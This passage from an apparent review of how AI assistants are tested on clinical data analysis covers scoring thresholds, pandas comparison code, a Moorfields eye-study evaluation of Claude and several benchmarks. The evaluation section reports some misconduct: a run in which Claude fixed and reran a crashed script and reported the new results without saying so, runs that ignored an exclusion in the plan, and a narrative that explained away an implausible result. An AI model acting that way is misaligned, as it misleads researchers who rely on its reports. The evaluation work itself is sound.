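|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | White and Black African | −1.29 (−2.32 to −0.25) | −1.29 (−2.32 to −0.25) |
| BMI | in paid work at 19 and not | 0.75 (0.34 to 1.16) | 0.75 (0.34 to 1.16) |
| BMI | male and female | −0.68 (−1.02 to −0.33) | −0.66 (−1.01 to −0.31) |
| income (£) | White and Black African | 54.2 (−6.04 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| income (£) | in paid work at 19 and not | −38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | 10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
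| income (£) | male and female | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |

The income error changed two conclusions. In the reference data, the difference between the ethnic groups was uncertain because its interval included zero. In Ministral's data, it was three times as large and looked firmly established. The association between paid work at 19 and later income changed from clearly negative to weakly positive. The difference between men and women shrank, but not enough to change the conclusion.

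Ministral also made a mistake in the sex variable, creating missing values that the reference did not have. This moved the BMI estimate only from −0.68 to −0.66, because most of the remaining values were correct. A researcher could not have told from the two faulty columns which one mattered. Testing the income task alone might also have missed the problem, since Ministral fully completed that task in two of its three attempts.

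These regressions check only one pair of datasets and do not measure how often a model's errors change a finding. The method is useful because errors in different columns can be compared by their effect on the same downstream estimate.

### Testing the 95% threshold

RRBench counts a categorical variable as correct if at least 95% of its cells match the reference. Nixon and colleagues chose this threshold to allow for small differences in categories, for example where the survey changed its coding over the years. When they tried other thresholds, scores were similar from 80% to 95% but fell steeply at 100%, so many of the variables counted as correct differ from the reference in at least a few cells.

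A few wrong cells can damage a study. The boundary error that Wu and colleagues found affected 184 of the 7,802 eyes in their dataset. If a column marking each eye as in or out of the cohort had 184 wrong cells, it would still agree with the reference in 97.6% of its cells and would pass.

Comparing the lists of eyes would have exposed this error immediately, but comparing the final estimates would not have. The reference cohort had 5,978 eyes, and its main hazard ratio, which relates an eye's starting vision to how soon it reaches good vision, was 1.434. One run with all 5,978 eyes and another with only 5,794 both reported 1.427. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run.

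A percentage threshold works much worse for rare conditions. If 4% of patients have had a stroke, a column with no strokes recorded still agrees with the reference in 96% of its cells and would pass a 95% threshold. For columns like this, precision and sensitivity for the rare category are better measures than overall agreement.

RRBench's limit for numerical variables is very strict. If an HbA1c column has 10,000 values spread over a range of 10 percentage points, and one value is wrong by a single point, the root mean square error is 0.01. Dividing by the range gives 0.001, which is ten times the limit. A column of diagnoses for those 10,000 patients could have 500 wrong cells and still pass.

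### Tolerances for a final estimate

Tests that score output against published findings usually allow a margin around each number. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat 20 studies based on a US cancer registry. They counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one and as close if it was within 10%.

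Such a margin makes sense when the data have changed since publication, as some of the registry's had. It is too generous when the assistant and the reference use the same table. If one HbA1c test in twenty is a placeholder zero, leaving the zeros in lowers the mean by exactly 5%, which would still count as reproduced. The eye cohort, which was 3.1% too small, would also pass, as would a hazard ratio that moved from 0.98 to 1.02, even though it changed direction. Near zero, a percentage margin is too strict, because reporting a difference of 0.02 instead of 0.01 is an error of 100%.

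The headline score can also depend on the choice of margin. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies, and its average effect size was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of them and within 0.20 in 50%. These percentages exclude 11 studies for which the model produced no valid estimate, and counting those as failures lowers them to 22% and 47%.

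A mismatch in the final number doesn't show what caused it. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 420 failures when their agent couldn't reproduce a claim. They attributed 251 failures to unavailable or changed data and 48 to the agent, and suspected that 20 came from mistakes in their own scoring. A team that tests on its own data avoids most of the data problems but can still make scoring mistakes.

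For a test in which both sides start from the same table, these limits are a reasonable starting point:

| what the test compares | allowed difference |
|---|---|
| patients in the cohort | none |
| counts | none |
| categories | none, apart from differences in wording and any exceptions written down beforehand |
| measurements | rounding |
| estimates from a fixed calculation | rounding |
| estimates that use random numbers, such as multiple imputation | the spread of the reference analysis over several random seeds |

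The exceptions for categories replace RRBench's blanket 5% allowance. If the reference team thinks "refused" and "not applicable" are interchangeable for its purposes, it can list that pair, and the assistant gets no allowance for other mistakes. The scoring program also has to match labels that differ only in wording, such as the income bands "25-50" and "25 to 50", or it will reject correct columns.

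### Comparing tables in pandas

The comparison should start with the patients and match rows by identifier. Comparing row 1 with row 1 and row 2 with row 2 fails if the assistant has sorted the table differently. With the reference in `ref` and the assistant's output in `out`:

```python
lost  = set(ref["id"]) - set(out["id"])
added = set(out["id"]) - set(ref["id"])
both  = ref.merge(out, on="id", suffixes=("_ref", "_out"),
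                  validate="one_to_one")
a, b  = both["hba1c_ref"], both["hba1c_out"]
wrong = (a.isna() != b.isna()) | ((a - b).abs() > 0.005)
```

`lost` contains P02 for the script with `age > 65` and P07 for the script that drops untested patients. Sets don't keep duplicates, so they would not show that a join had duplicated P06, but `validate` would.

The last line marks a cell as wrong if it is missing in only one of the tables or if the two values differ by more than rounding. Both conditions are necessary, because a scoring script can contain the same silent errors as the scripts it scores. The obvious error measure for a numerical column, `((a - b) ** 2).mean()`, misses the mistake in the script that leaves P07's zero in. The reference value is missing, so the difference is missing too, and pandas leaves it out of the average. The column gets an error of 0 even though its mean is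 5.8 instead of 8.7. The obvious test for categories, `(a == b).mean()`, treats two missing values as unequal, so a perfect copy of the reference column would score two out of three.

After finding the wrong cells, the team can weigh them by their effect on the main result. It replaces one column of the reference data with the assistant's version, reruns the reference analysis and records how far the estimate moves. It repeats this for each of the other columns and then for all columns together, since errors can cancel out or add up. Dividing each shift by the standard error of the reference estimate makes the shifts comparable. In Nixon and colleagues' regressions, Ministral's data moved the estimate for paid work and income by about 3.7 standard errors and the estimate for sex and BMI by about 0.1.

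These weights help show which errors to fix first, but they should not determine whether an output passes. The income error has no weight in a regression on BMI, but it would become serious if a colleague reused the file to study earnings. The 184 missing eyes hardly moved the main estimate, but a paper based on that run would report the wrong number of eyes in its first table. The results should therefore list cohort differences separately, whatever their weight.

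RRBench's agents wrote R, but its scoring program is in Python and reads only the finished datasets, so the same method works for pandas output. Scores for pandas code may differ, however. Models have probably seen more Python than R in training, which could make their pandas code better, but some mistakes are easier to notice in R. By default, R's `mean()` returns `NA` if any value is missing, whereas pandas skips missing values, so a failure to handle them can go unnoticed.

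## Testing a whole analysis, from plan to written result

RRBench covers only one stage of a study, preparing the variables. A study also needs a research question, an analysis plan, a statistical model and a write-up of the results, and errors can arise at any of these stages or between them. Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all these stages, using records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

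### The reference analysis

In *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor Therapy*, Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020) followed 7,802 patients with wet macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. The treatment is a series of injections into the eye, often over several years. The study includes only the first eye treated in each patient, and the public dataset covers 118,255 clinic visits between October 2008 and February 2020. The team also released its R script, so Wu and colleagues could compare both Claude's code and its results with the originals. Three of the new study's five authors had worked on the old one.

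Eye clinics score vision by the letters a patient can read on a chart. The analysis measures how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters, how long it stays at 70 or above, and how long it takes to fall to 35 or below. Many patients' records end before these events happen, so the analysis needs methods that allow for incomplete follow-up:

- A survival curve shows the share of eyes that have not yet had the event at each point in time, and the median is the time by which half of them have had it.
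- A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups, so a ratio of 1.43 per five letters of starting vision means that eyes starting five letters better reached the target at a 43% higher rate.
- Concordance is the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, with 0.5 no better than chance and 1 perfect.

For the first outcome, the reference analysis leaves out all but 5,978 eyes, presumably because the others could already read 70 letters at the start. It gives a hazard ratio of 1.434 per five letters of starting vision and a concordance of 0.749.

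### Three prompts and 27 runs

Wu and colleagues wrote three prompts, each leaving Claude less to decide than the one before. With all three, Claude had the data and the data dictionary, but not the original paper or script.

| prompt | additional material | task |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | propose two research questions |
| B | a general description of the three outcomes | write an analysis plan, carry it out and write up the results |
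| C | a detailed plan written by the researchers | carry it out and write up the results |

Each prompt ran three times in each of the Chat, Code and Cowork modes, always in a new session, for a total of 27 runs. Of the 18 runs with prompts B and C, 17 produced results and one, in Cowork, failed completely.

Prompt A produced 18 questions. Two graders scored them out of 5, giving averages of 4.2 for clinical importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. Six questions were about the same prominent yes-or-no column, which records whether a patient completed the first course of injections on time. The more novel questions, on withheld injections and ethnic disparities, scored only 2 for feasibility because the file lacked the necessary variables. Researchers therefore still need to check that their data can answer the questions an assistant suggests.

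### From the plan to the code

The results for the first outcome show where the runs differed from the reference. Hazard ratios are per five letters unless the table gives another unit.

| run | eyes | hazard ratio for starting vision |
|---|---|---|
| reference | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| B, Chat 1 | 5,794 | none (script crashed) |
| B, Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter |
| B, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 |
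| B, Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| B, Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 |
| C, Chat 1, 2 and 3 | 5,978 | 1.260, 1.219, 1.430 |
| C, Code 1, 2 and 3 | 5,978 | 1.264, 1.436, 1.430 |
| C, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
| C, Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
| C, Cowork 3 | none | none |

The strict inequality described earlier cost all six Chat and Code runs with prompt B the same 184 eyes, and one Cowork run also came out 184 short. Wu and colleagues think that Claude uses strict inequalities by default when nobody specifies the boundary. With prompt C, where the plan spelled out the entry rules, seven of the eight completed runs had the right cohort. (The article's text counts all eight as correct, but its table of results gives 5,809 eyes for one of them.)

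In all nine plans for prompt B, Claude chose survival curves and a Cox model (the regression that produces hazard ratios), the same two main methods as the reference. But the quality of a plan did not predict the quality of its code. The most precise plan, from the first Chat run, called for starting vision to be entered in the model as a number, in steps of five letters. The script entered it as a set of categories and crashed. The most detailed plan, from the second Cowork run, excluded the number of injections from the model, but the code included it, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

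Nine plans are too few to show that planning and coding ability are unrelated. Gaps in a plan may also carry over into the code. The three Code-mode plans were nearly identical, none properly specified the units for vision, and all three scripts used single letters. Even a precise plan does not guarantee that the code will follow it. Wu and colleagues suggest that models write prose and code through functionally distinct processes, or that details of the plan get lost in a long session, but they did not test either explanation.

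Prompt C caused a different error. The number of injections grows as treatment continues. A Cox model can handle a variable that changes over time if the table has several rows per patient, each covering one interval. *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026) explains that the program uses the current values each time an event occurs. The researchers' plan called for a table in this format but excluded the injection count from the model's formula, and explained why. All eight completed runs included the count. Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs reproduce a pattern shown in a plan more reliably than a deliberate omission.

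In four of those runs the hazard ratio dropped to between 1.219 and 1.264. In the other four it stayed between 1.430 and 1.436, so comparing the main estimate with the reference would have missed them, and someone has to read the formula to catch the error.

It is less clear that including the injection count was bad statistics. The abstract by Fu and colleagues lists it as a predictor of good vision, with a hazard ratio of 1.12. A note to the results table in the new study describes it as a required variable that the runs failed to treat as changing over time. The runs did depart from the plan, which matters in itself because a researcher who excludes a variable expects it to stay out. But the finding is better evidence about following instructions than about choosing the right statistical model.

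### The same result in different units

The hazard ratio of 1.075 in five of the runs looks like a large error. It is 25% below the reference, and a scoring program that compared the two numbers would reject it. But it describes a difference of one letter, and the reference describes a difference of five. In a Cox model, each additional letter multiplies the rate by the same amount, so the ratio for five letters is

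1.075⁵ = 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 ≈ 1.436

The remaining difference from 1.434 comes from rounding. A value printed as 1.075 could be anything from 1.0745 to 1.0755, which gives 1.432 to 1.439 for five letters.

Wu and colleagues list the choice of units among failures of clinical judgement, because eye specialists normally report results per five letters, or one line on the chart. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since a clinician would have to convert the figure before comparing it with other studies, but the estimate is correct. A test should therefore record the unit of every reference value and convert the output to that unit before scoring it. Hazard ratios multiply with each additional letter, so dividing the five-letter ratio of 1.434 by five, or multiplying the one-letter ratio of 1.075 by five, would give a meaningless number.

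### A change of programming language

In several Cowork runs, Claude used Python where the reference used R. In the second Cowork run with prompt C, the Python code split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals. The table had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. According to R Documentation's *survConcordance*, values of 0.6 to 0.7 are common in survival data, so a researcher could easily have taken 0.867 as a sign of an exceptionally good model.

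Extra rows should not inflate concordance on their own. Terry Therneau, who develops R's survival package, answered a related question in a mailing list post, *counting process form of a cox model (cluster(id))* (2006). Therneau calls the multiple rows "just a computational trick", because the calculation uses only one row per person at any moment, provided the intervals do not overlap. Splitting an interval in two without changing its values therefore does not change the hazard ratio. Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated concordance to the splitting and to differences between R and Python libraries. The Python code may have compared rows instead of patients, so that patients with many rows counted many times.

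The problem was not visible in the final output. Someone who knew how many rows to expect would have caught it from the row count, and a count of events per patient might also have revealed it. Rocke (2017), in *Extensions to the Cox Model*, notes that a patient in such a table can have many rows but never more than one event.

### The written results

Claude wrote two accounts of each analysis, a plain report of the numbers and a narrative in the style of a paper. Wu and colleagues compared the plain report line by line with the log of the code's printed output. The numbers matched in nearly all runs, so invented figures were not the main problem. But a report could match the log and still contain wrong numbers. One run with prompt C used an incorrect cohort for the second outcome, and its report described that cohort accurately. In the run that crashed, Claude corrected the script, ran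 it again and reported the new results without mentioning the change, so a reader would have had a report whose results did not come from the script supplied with it.

A clinician then rated the 17 narratives as satisfactory or not on interpretation, clinical implications, and agreement with the published paper. Eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues on one or two criteria, and two had errors that could mislead a doctor.

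In one of these two, from prompt B, the main hazard ratio was 1.427, close to the reference. But Claude also reported that the choice of drug had a significant effect on reaching 70 letters, and concluded that aflibercept was superior for this outcome. The published study found no such effect.

The other was the run with too many rows. Its hazard ratio for the second outcome pointed in the wrong direction, implying that eyes with better starting vision lost good vision sooner. Claude wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision, but did not go back to the code. Readers could have taken "paradoxically" as a sign that someone had considered the result and believed it.

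Seven of the eight satisfactory narratives came from flawed analyses, so a good narrative was not evidence of a good analysis either. Three came from runs that used the wrong cohort, of 5,794 eyes, and four from runs that included the injection count in the formula, contrary to the plan. Only the run with the least specific plan produced a satisfactory narrative from an analysis with the right cohort and without the injection count.

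### Asking for diagnostics

A Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. If better starting vision helps a lot in the first year and hardly at all by the fifth, a single ratio describes neither period well. None of the original runs tested this assumption, although it was mentioned in the text of one.

In a second phase, Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for diagnostics and for any problems to be corrected. Claude then did the requested checks in 17 of 18 runs. (The article is inconsistent about which checks these were, naming tests for explanatory variables that overlap too much in one passage and tests of the constant hazard ratio in another.) This suggests that the model could do the checks and had left them out because nobody asked for them. Similarly, the agents in Chen and Arifuzzaman's test mentioned more data problems when their routine included questions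 about them. Adding a list of checks to the plan takes little effort, but the list only covers problems that the people who wrote it thought of.

### Testing the model's memory

To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues questioned Claude in separate sessions with no files attached. Claude could give the published cohort size and hazard ratios, but it could not reproduce the R script and gave the wrong column names. It also could not correctly state the mean or the number of missing values for a column whose statistics had never been published.

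In the memory test, the model gave the cohort size as 5,978, but its code produced 5,794 and its reports used the second figure. This is good evidence that the results came from running code. It is weaker evidence about the plans, because a model that knows the paper could have taken its methods from it. The researchers could not rule out that the recalled figures came from a live web search instead of training.

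### Problems with the reference

The same diagnostics showed that several key variables in the reference, including starting vision, violated the assumption of a constant hazard ratio. An assistant that handled this properly might have reached a different estimate and lost marks for it.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the original script for ignoring clustering by patient, which means treating several rows from one person as independent. This is probably less serious, because the study has one eye per patient and each outcome is a single event. Therneau and Rocke consider the extra rows harmless in that situation.

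The public data also differ from the original. To protect patients' identities, the released file gives age only in bands such as 70 to 79, according to R Documentation's *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data*. The published analysis used exact ages and found a hazard ratio of 0.88 per five years. Wu and colleagues faulted one narrative for reporting no significant effect of age, in contrast to the paper. Claude's model may have caused that difference, but the coarser ages could have contributed.

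The completed runs agreed almost perfectly on all three medians from the survival curves, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this part of an analysis may be dependable. The medians for reaching 70 letters and for falling to 35 also match the published ones. But for the time an eye stays at 70 letters or above, the runs gave a median of 0.54 years, while the published figure is 1.1. The article does not explain the difference. The released script may define this outcome differently from the paper, or all the runs may contain the same mistake. Until someone establishes which, the agreement between runs on this outcome shows that they are consistent but is little evidence that they are correct.

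### How far the results apply

The study tested one model on one dataset, with three runs for each combination of prompt and mode. Three runs are too few to estimate well how often an error occurs. The comparison between modes is even weaker, because Chat, Code and Cowork differ in their tools and computing environments as well as in autonomy.

Researchers had also cleaned the dataset by hand before releasing it. Claude therefore had fewer chances to mishandle placeholder codes, mixed units or inconsistent text, and might do worse on raw hospital records. However, the last runs took place in early July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The error counts describe Sonnet 4.6 and should not serve as estimates for a current assistant. A new test is needed to find out whether newer models still depart from their own plans.

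### The proposed taxonomy and framework

Wu and colleagues sorted the errors they found by the stage at which each one arose, and proposed a remedy for each:

| stage | error | proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| plan | repeated runs in one mode leave the same gaps | compare plans from different modes |
| plan | wording such as "may be used" leaves a choice open | write requirements, not suggestions |
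| plan to code | the code does not follow the plan | have an expert compare the formula with the plan |
| plan to code | the cohort has the wrong boundary | state whether each limit is included |
| plan to code | a change of language alters the result | specify the language and check the number of rows |
| plan to code | the model uses unusual units or an excluded variable | give reasons for exclusions and check the formula line by line |
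| plan to code | nobody tests the model's assumptions | put the tests in the plan |
| code to report | the report describes a different run from the script | match the report to the script's log |
| code to report | a wrong estimate leads to misleading text | have an expert check the direction of effects |
| code to narrative | the text makes a clinical claim that the results do not support | have a clinician compare the text with the output |
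| code to narrative | the text explains away an implausible result | require a check of biological plausibility |

The study supports some of these remedies better than others. The cohort error nearly disappeared when the entry rules were spelled out, and asking for diagnostics usually produced them. Giving reasons for an exclusion did not work. The plan in prompt C already gave them, and Claude included the variable anyway. Wu and colleagues also recommend Chat mode for precise plans, but the most precise Chat plan led to the script that crashed. The study did not try most of the other remedies.

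The accompanying framework for testing new models has seven elements:

1. Use a real dataset with a validated reference analysis.
2. Score each stage separately.
3. Give the task at all three levels of guidance.
4. Inspect the formulas, entry rules and row structure as well as the estimates.
5. Compare the code directly with the plan.
6. Have a clinician review the interpretation.
7. Turn recurring errors into a checklist, and track which ones disappear and which new ones appear with each model.

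The framework is meant for a team's own unpublished data. The first element is demanding, as the weaknesses of the Moorfields reference show.

The fourth and fifth elements account for most of the work and require someone who can read statistical code. Wu and colleagues argue that this checking significantly offsets the time an assistant saves, and that experienced analysts benefit much more than novices, who cannot audit its output. Both claims are plausible, but the article includes no timings or comparison of users with different levels of experience.

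## What published tests report about error rates

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the Moorfields study, made no calculation errors in a 2026 test of descriptive statistics. In another 2026 test, on intensive-care records, it answered only 53% of the questions correctly. These results are compatible because the tests differ in their questions, the information given to the model and the criteria for a correct answer, and the scores mean little without those details.

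### BioDSBench and DSWizard

*Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (Wang, Danek and colleagues, 2024) introduced BioDSBench, an early large benchmark built from 39 published studies with public patient data. It has 293 tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. Each covers one step of a study, such as summarising the patients or drawing a survival curve. The model received the question, a description of the tables and correct code for any earlier steps it needed, so its mistakes could not carry over from one task to the next. Its code then had to pass all of the task's tests. When the output was a table, the tests checked its size and summary statistics for each column, so a table with a few wrong cells could still pass.

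Wang and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and graded the Python tasks by the number of distinct operations in the reference solution:

| difficulty | operations | typical success on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| easy | fewer than 10 | 40–80% |
| medium | 10–15 | 15–40% |
| hard | more than 15 | 5–15% |

Step-by-step plans written by people raised accuracy from 35.3% to 56.6%. Letting a model revise its code after seeing error messages and test results raised accuracy from 34.3% to 45.5%. The second gain is a poor estimate of the improvement researchers would see in ordinary use, because they have no such tests.

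A small user study has the same problem. Five medical researchers with varying coding skills used an assistant that could write and debug code to work through tasks from up to three of the studies. About 80% of the code they submitted came from the assistant. They rated its usability at 4.0 out of 5 and the quality of its output at 3.4. The study shows that medical researchers will build on an assistant's code, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a silent error, because they submitted their code only once it had passed all the tests.

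In 2026, the journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published a later version of this work with a new agent, DSWizard. According to BioDSA's *DSWizard*, the project's web page, the agent first explores the tables and writes a plan in plain language. It revises the plan until nothing in it is ambiguous, then turns it into Python code and repairs any crashes. On the 128 Python tasks, the first-attempt scores were:

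| method | easy (30 tasks) | medium (38) | hard (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSWizard | 90% | 76% | 48% or 55% |
| PlanPrompt, a simpler method that uses a plan | 63% | 58% | 48% or 55% |
| five other methods | 50–63% | 29–45% | 3–13% |

DSWizard's score on hard tasks is 48% in the web page's summary but 55% in its chart, which gives 48% as PlanPrompt's score. According to the page, DSWizard scored best only on easy and medium tasks, so the chart's two labels are probably swapped and 48% is more likely to be correct. The two figures differ by only four tasks, and with 60 tasks the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result supports no estimate more precise than about half.

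The methods without a plan did no better on hard tasks than the models had in 2024, so most of the improvement seems to come from planning, not from newer models. BioDSBench uses fairly clean, standardised data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so even the higher scores may not carry over to raw hospital records.

### Calculations on clean tables

When the table is clean and the request is precise, recent assistants make very few mistakes. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, Sebo and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two sample tables from the statistics program Stata. One describes 74 cars and the other the climate of 956 US cities. They asked each model for counts, missing values, means, medians, quartiles and percentages. Each model received each table twice as pasted text, twice as a Word file and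 twice as an Excel file.

The two models gave identical answers every time. Of 104 distinct results, 96 matched Stata's, and the other eight were all quartiles, which the models defined differently. The published figure of 576 matches out of 624 counts each result six times. For the 74 car prices, Stata takes the 19th-lowest price, 4,195, as the first quartile, while the models took the point a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th, which is 4,220.25. Both definitions are valid, and the models reproduced Stata's values when Sebo and Wang specified Stata's definition, so the error rate was zero rather than 7.7%.

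The models' definition is also the default in pandas, so they may have run pandas code, although Sebo and Wang could not tell from the output. The ability to run code probably matters a great deal. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) reports a test of 25 questions, each asked five times, about trials that cooled newborns to limit brain injury. When ChatGPT had the table in its prompt but no database tools, 12.0% of its answers fell within the allowed margin, usually 5%. For a system that could query the database, the figure was 66.4%. The questions were harder than Sebo and Wang's, with filters on several conditions, so the lack of tools may not explain all of ChatGPT's failures. Because the test had only 25 distinct questions, the 95% confidence interval for the better system is wide, from 48% to 83%.

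Sebo and Wang's test offered few opportunities for silent errors. The prompt stated which columns held categories and which held measurements, and the task required no joins or cohort selection. The task resembles calculating the mean HbA1c after someone has selected the patients, dealt with "<4.0" and removed the zero.

### Finding what is wrong with a table

Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SLEUTHBENCH*, tested whether models could find such problems. They planted known patterns in six public tables of 1,000 rows each, on subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire. Some patterns were faults in the data, such as a category label that really means "missing", or a group too small to support any conclusion. Others were relationships, such as an outcome that rises with a variable up to a certain value and then falls. A separate program confirmed that each pattern was detectable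 in the final table. Six models then answered 140 questions each, using Python on a pandas DataFrame:

| model | faults in the data | relationships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| all six | 83.8% | 41.9% |

Despite the high scores for faults, models are likely to find fewer in ordinary use, because the test questions point to the problem. One asks which column marks the bad rows, and another asks whether any category has unusually high or low outcomes. A researcher who asks for a mean gives no such hint. Chen and Arifuzzaman's agents also found fewer faults when their instructions did not ask about data problems.

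Relationships are harder to find because the model has to choose both the variables and the method. The models found 51.0% of them when the question used statistical terms, but only 32.8% when it described a practical concern. Jia and colleagues then gave the models ready-made summaries, including fitted curves that showed how each variable was related to the outcome. This raised the overall score for relationships from 41.9% to 68.0% but left the score for faults almost unchanged, at 84.0%. Such summaries could therefore help an assistant explore a table, but they are unlikely to reveal a placeholder code.

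### Questions built around epidemiological errors

The gout, glucose and cervical screening questions described earlier come from EPITRAP, the test that Ziletti and colleagues built for their system at Bayer. Each question contains one trap, an error already known to epidemiologists. An assistant passes if the logic of its query avoids that error by any method, and fails if it never runs a query. Other mistakes do not count, so the scores are an upper limit on the share of fully correct answers. EPITRAP has 156 questions for a large database of US hospital and clinic records in its original layout, and 153 for OMOP, a standard layout that many institutions use to make their databases compatible.

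Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded each response against a written description of the trap. They agreed on 82% of responses for the original layout and 87% for OMOP. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the original layout, chance agreement was about 53%, which gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.62. For OMOP, kappa was 0.75. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, settled the disagreements, which affected roughly one response in six. The same model writes the OMOP queries in one of the system's tools, so it may sometimes have judged its own work. No person graded the responses, so the error rate of the grading is unknown.

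Ziletti and colleagues compared a fixed sequence of steps with agents that could inspect the data and revise their queries:

| set-up | original layout | OMOP |
|---|---|---|
| fixed sequence | 50% | 49% |
| agents using Claude Sonnet 5 | 75–83% | 62–84% |
| agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72–75% | 57–75% |
| agents using gpt-oss-120b | 38–54% | 47–61% |

The ranges cover different prompts and different software for running the agent. On average, agents with Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek scored 27 points higher than the fixed sequence on the original layout and 20 points higher on OMOP. Agents with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, did no better than the fixed sequence, so a hospital that has to run a small model on its own server can't assume that using it as an agent will help.

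Some of the highest scores came from agents without the system's specialised query-writing tools. With Sonnet 5, removing these tools left accuracy about the same on the original layout and raised it from 75% to 84% on OMOP with the plain prompt. Without them, the agents made about twice as many tool calls but finished sooner.

Ziletti and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the agent to criticise its interpretation, study design and result. With one kind of software, the prompt raised Sonnet 5's score from 75% to 83% on the original layout and from 75% to 82% on OMOP, but with another it made no difference. In the remaining comparisons, the change ranged from a 4-point loss to a 9-point gain. With about 150 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The prompt increased tool calls by 27% and running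 time by 13%. In the Moorfields study, prompts that named specific checks usually produced them. A general instruction to reflect may be less effective because it does not specify which errors to look for.

The scores do not estimate how often the system fails in daily use, since most requests contain no deliberate trap. Ziletti and colleagues cite their earlier work for an accuracy of over 95% on routine descriptive questions. For research questions, they describe the failures they saw but do not count them. The system automatically expands a term such as "type 2 diabetes" into a list of diagnosis codes, and this list could cover more than the researcher intended. A hypothetical example would be a search for E11 that also included E10. Other lists looked complete but left out codes that the database actually used. Results could also change materially with the length of follow-up or the order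 of events. Users nevertheless reported that a guided session let them finish work that would normally take days or weeks.

### Questions the data cannot answer

*BioDSA-1K* tests whether agents recognise when a dataset lacks the information needed to judge a hypothesis. It includes 100 such cases, in which the hypothesis comes from a paper about other data. Agents could answer "true", "false" or "not verifiable". GPT-4o, writing a single script, recognised 63% of these cases, and o3-mini recognised 57%. An agent that used o3-mini to plan, run code and revise its plan recognised 92%.

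These models date from 2024 and January 2025. Their scores may overstate their accuracy. When a single script crashed, the agent answered "not verifiable" about 87% of the time. That answer is correct for all 100 of these hypotheses, so an agent could get credit because its code had failed. In the other 13% of crashes, the agent declared the hypothesis true or false with no result to support that answer.

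The main part of the test contains 1,029 hypotheses from published cancer research. Depending on the method and the type of study, agents called 5% to 16% of false hypotheses true and 9% to 19% of true ones false. These rates look low partly because the calculation never counts "not verifiable" as an error, so an agent that always gave this answer would have an error rate of zero.

Agents could also reach a correct verdict without repeating the original analysis. An LLM judge rated their findings as covering only about 20% to 25% of the evidence in the papers. Some of this gap may be because the agents tested the hypotheses in other valid ways.

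The 100 unanswerable hypotheses are probably easier to recognise than most clinical examples, because the whole dataset is about something else. The eight-patient table has a column that seems to answer a question about smoking, but one patient's entry is blank. An assistant could still calculate a percentage if 70% of the entries were blank.

### Rebuilding intensive-care concepts

Intensive-care research depends heavily on variables that are not stored in any column and must be derived from other data. Researchers identify sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), for example, from laboratory results, cultures, drugs and ventilator settings recorded at different times. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 63 such variables using the MIMIC-IV hospital records. The models received the layout of the raw tables and a function for querying them. Each question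 concerned one intensive-care stay, and an answer had to be within 1% of the reference value.

| model | measured directly | one intermediate step | two or more | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 51.0% | 41.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 54.1% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.1% | 47.8% | 36.7% | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows because a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. The models also had no written definitions of the clinical concepts to follow. Ossowski and colleagues warn that hospitals define these concepts differently, and that scoring an answer against one fixed definition is misleading if the model has not seen it. Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable answers under another definition. All of the models improved when they could use a library of functions that an LLM had written from clinical guidelines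 and checked against labelled cases.

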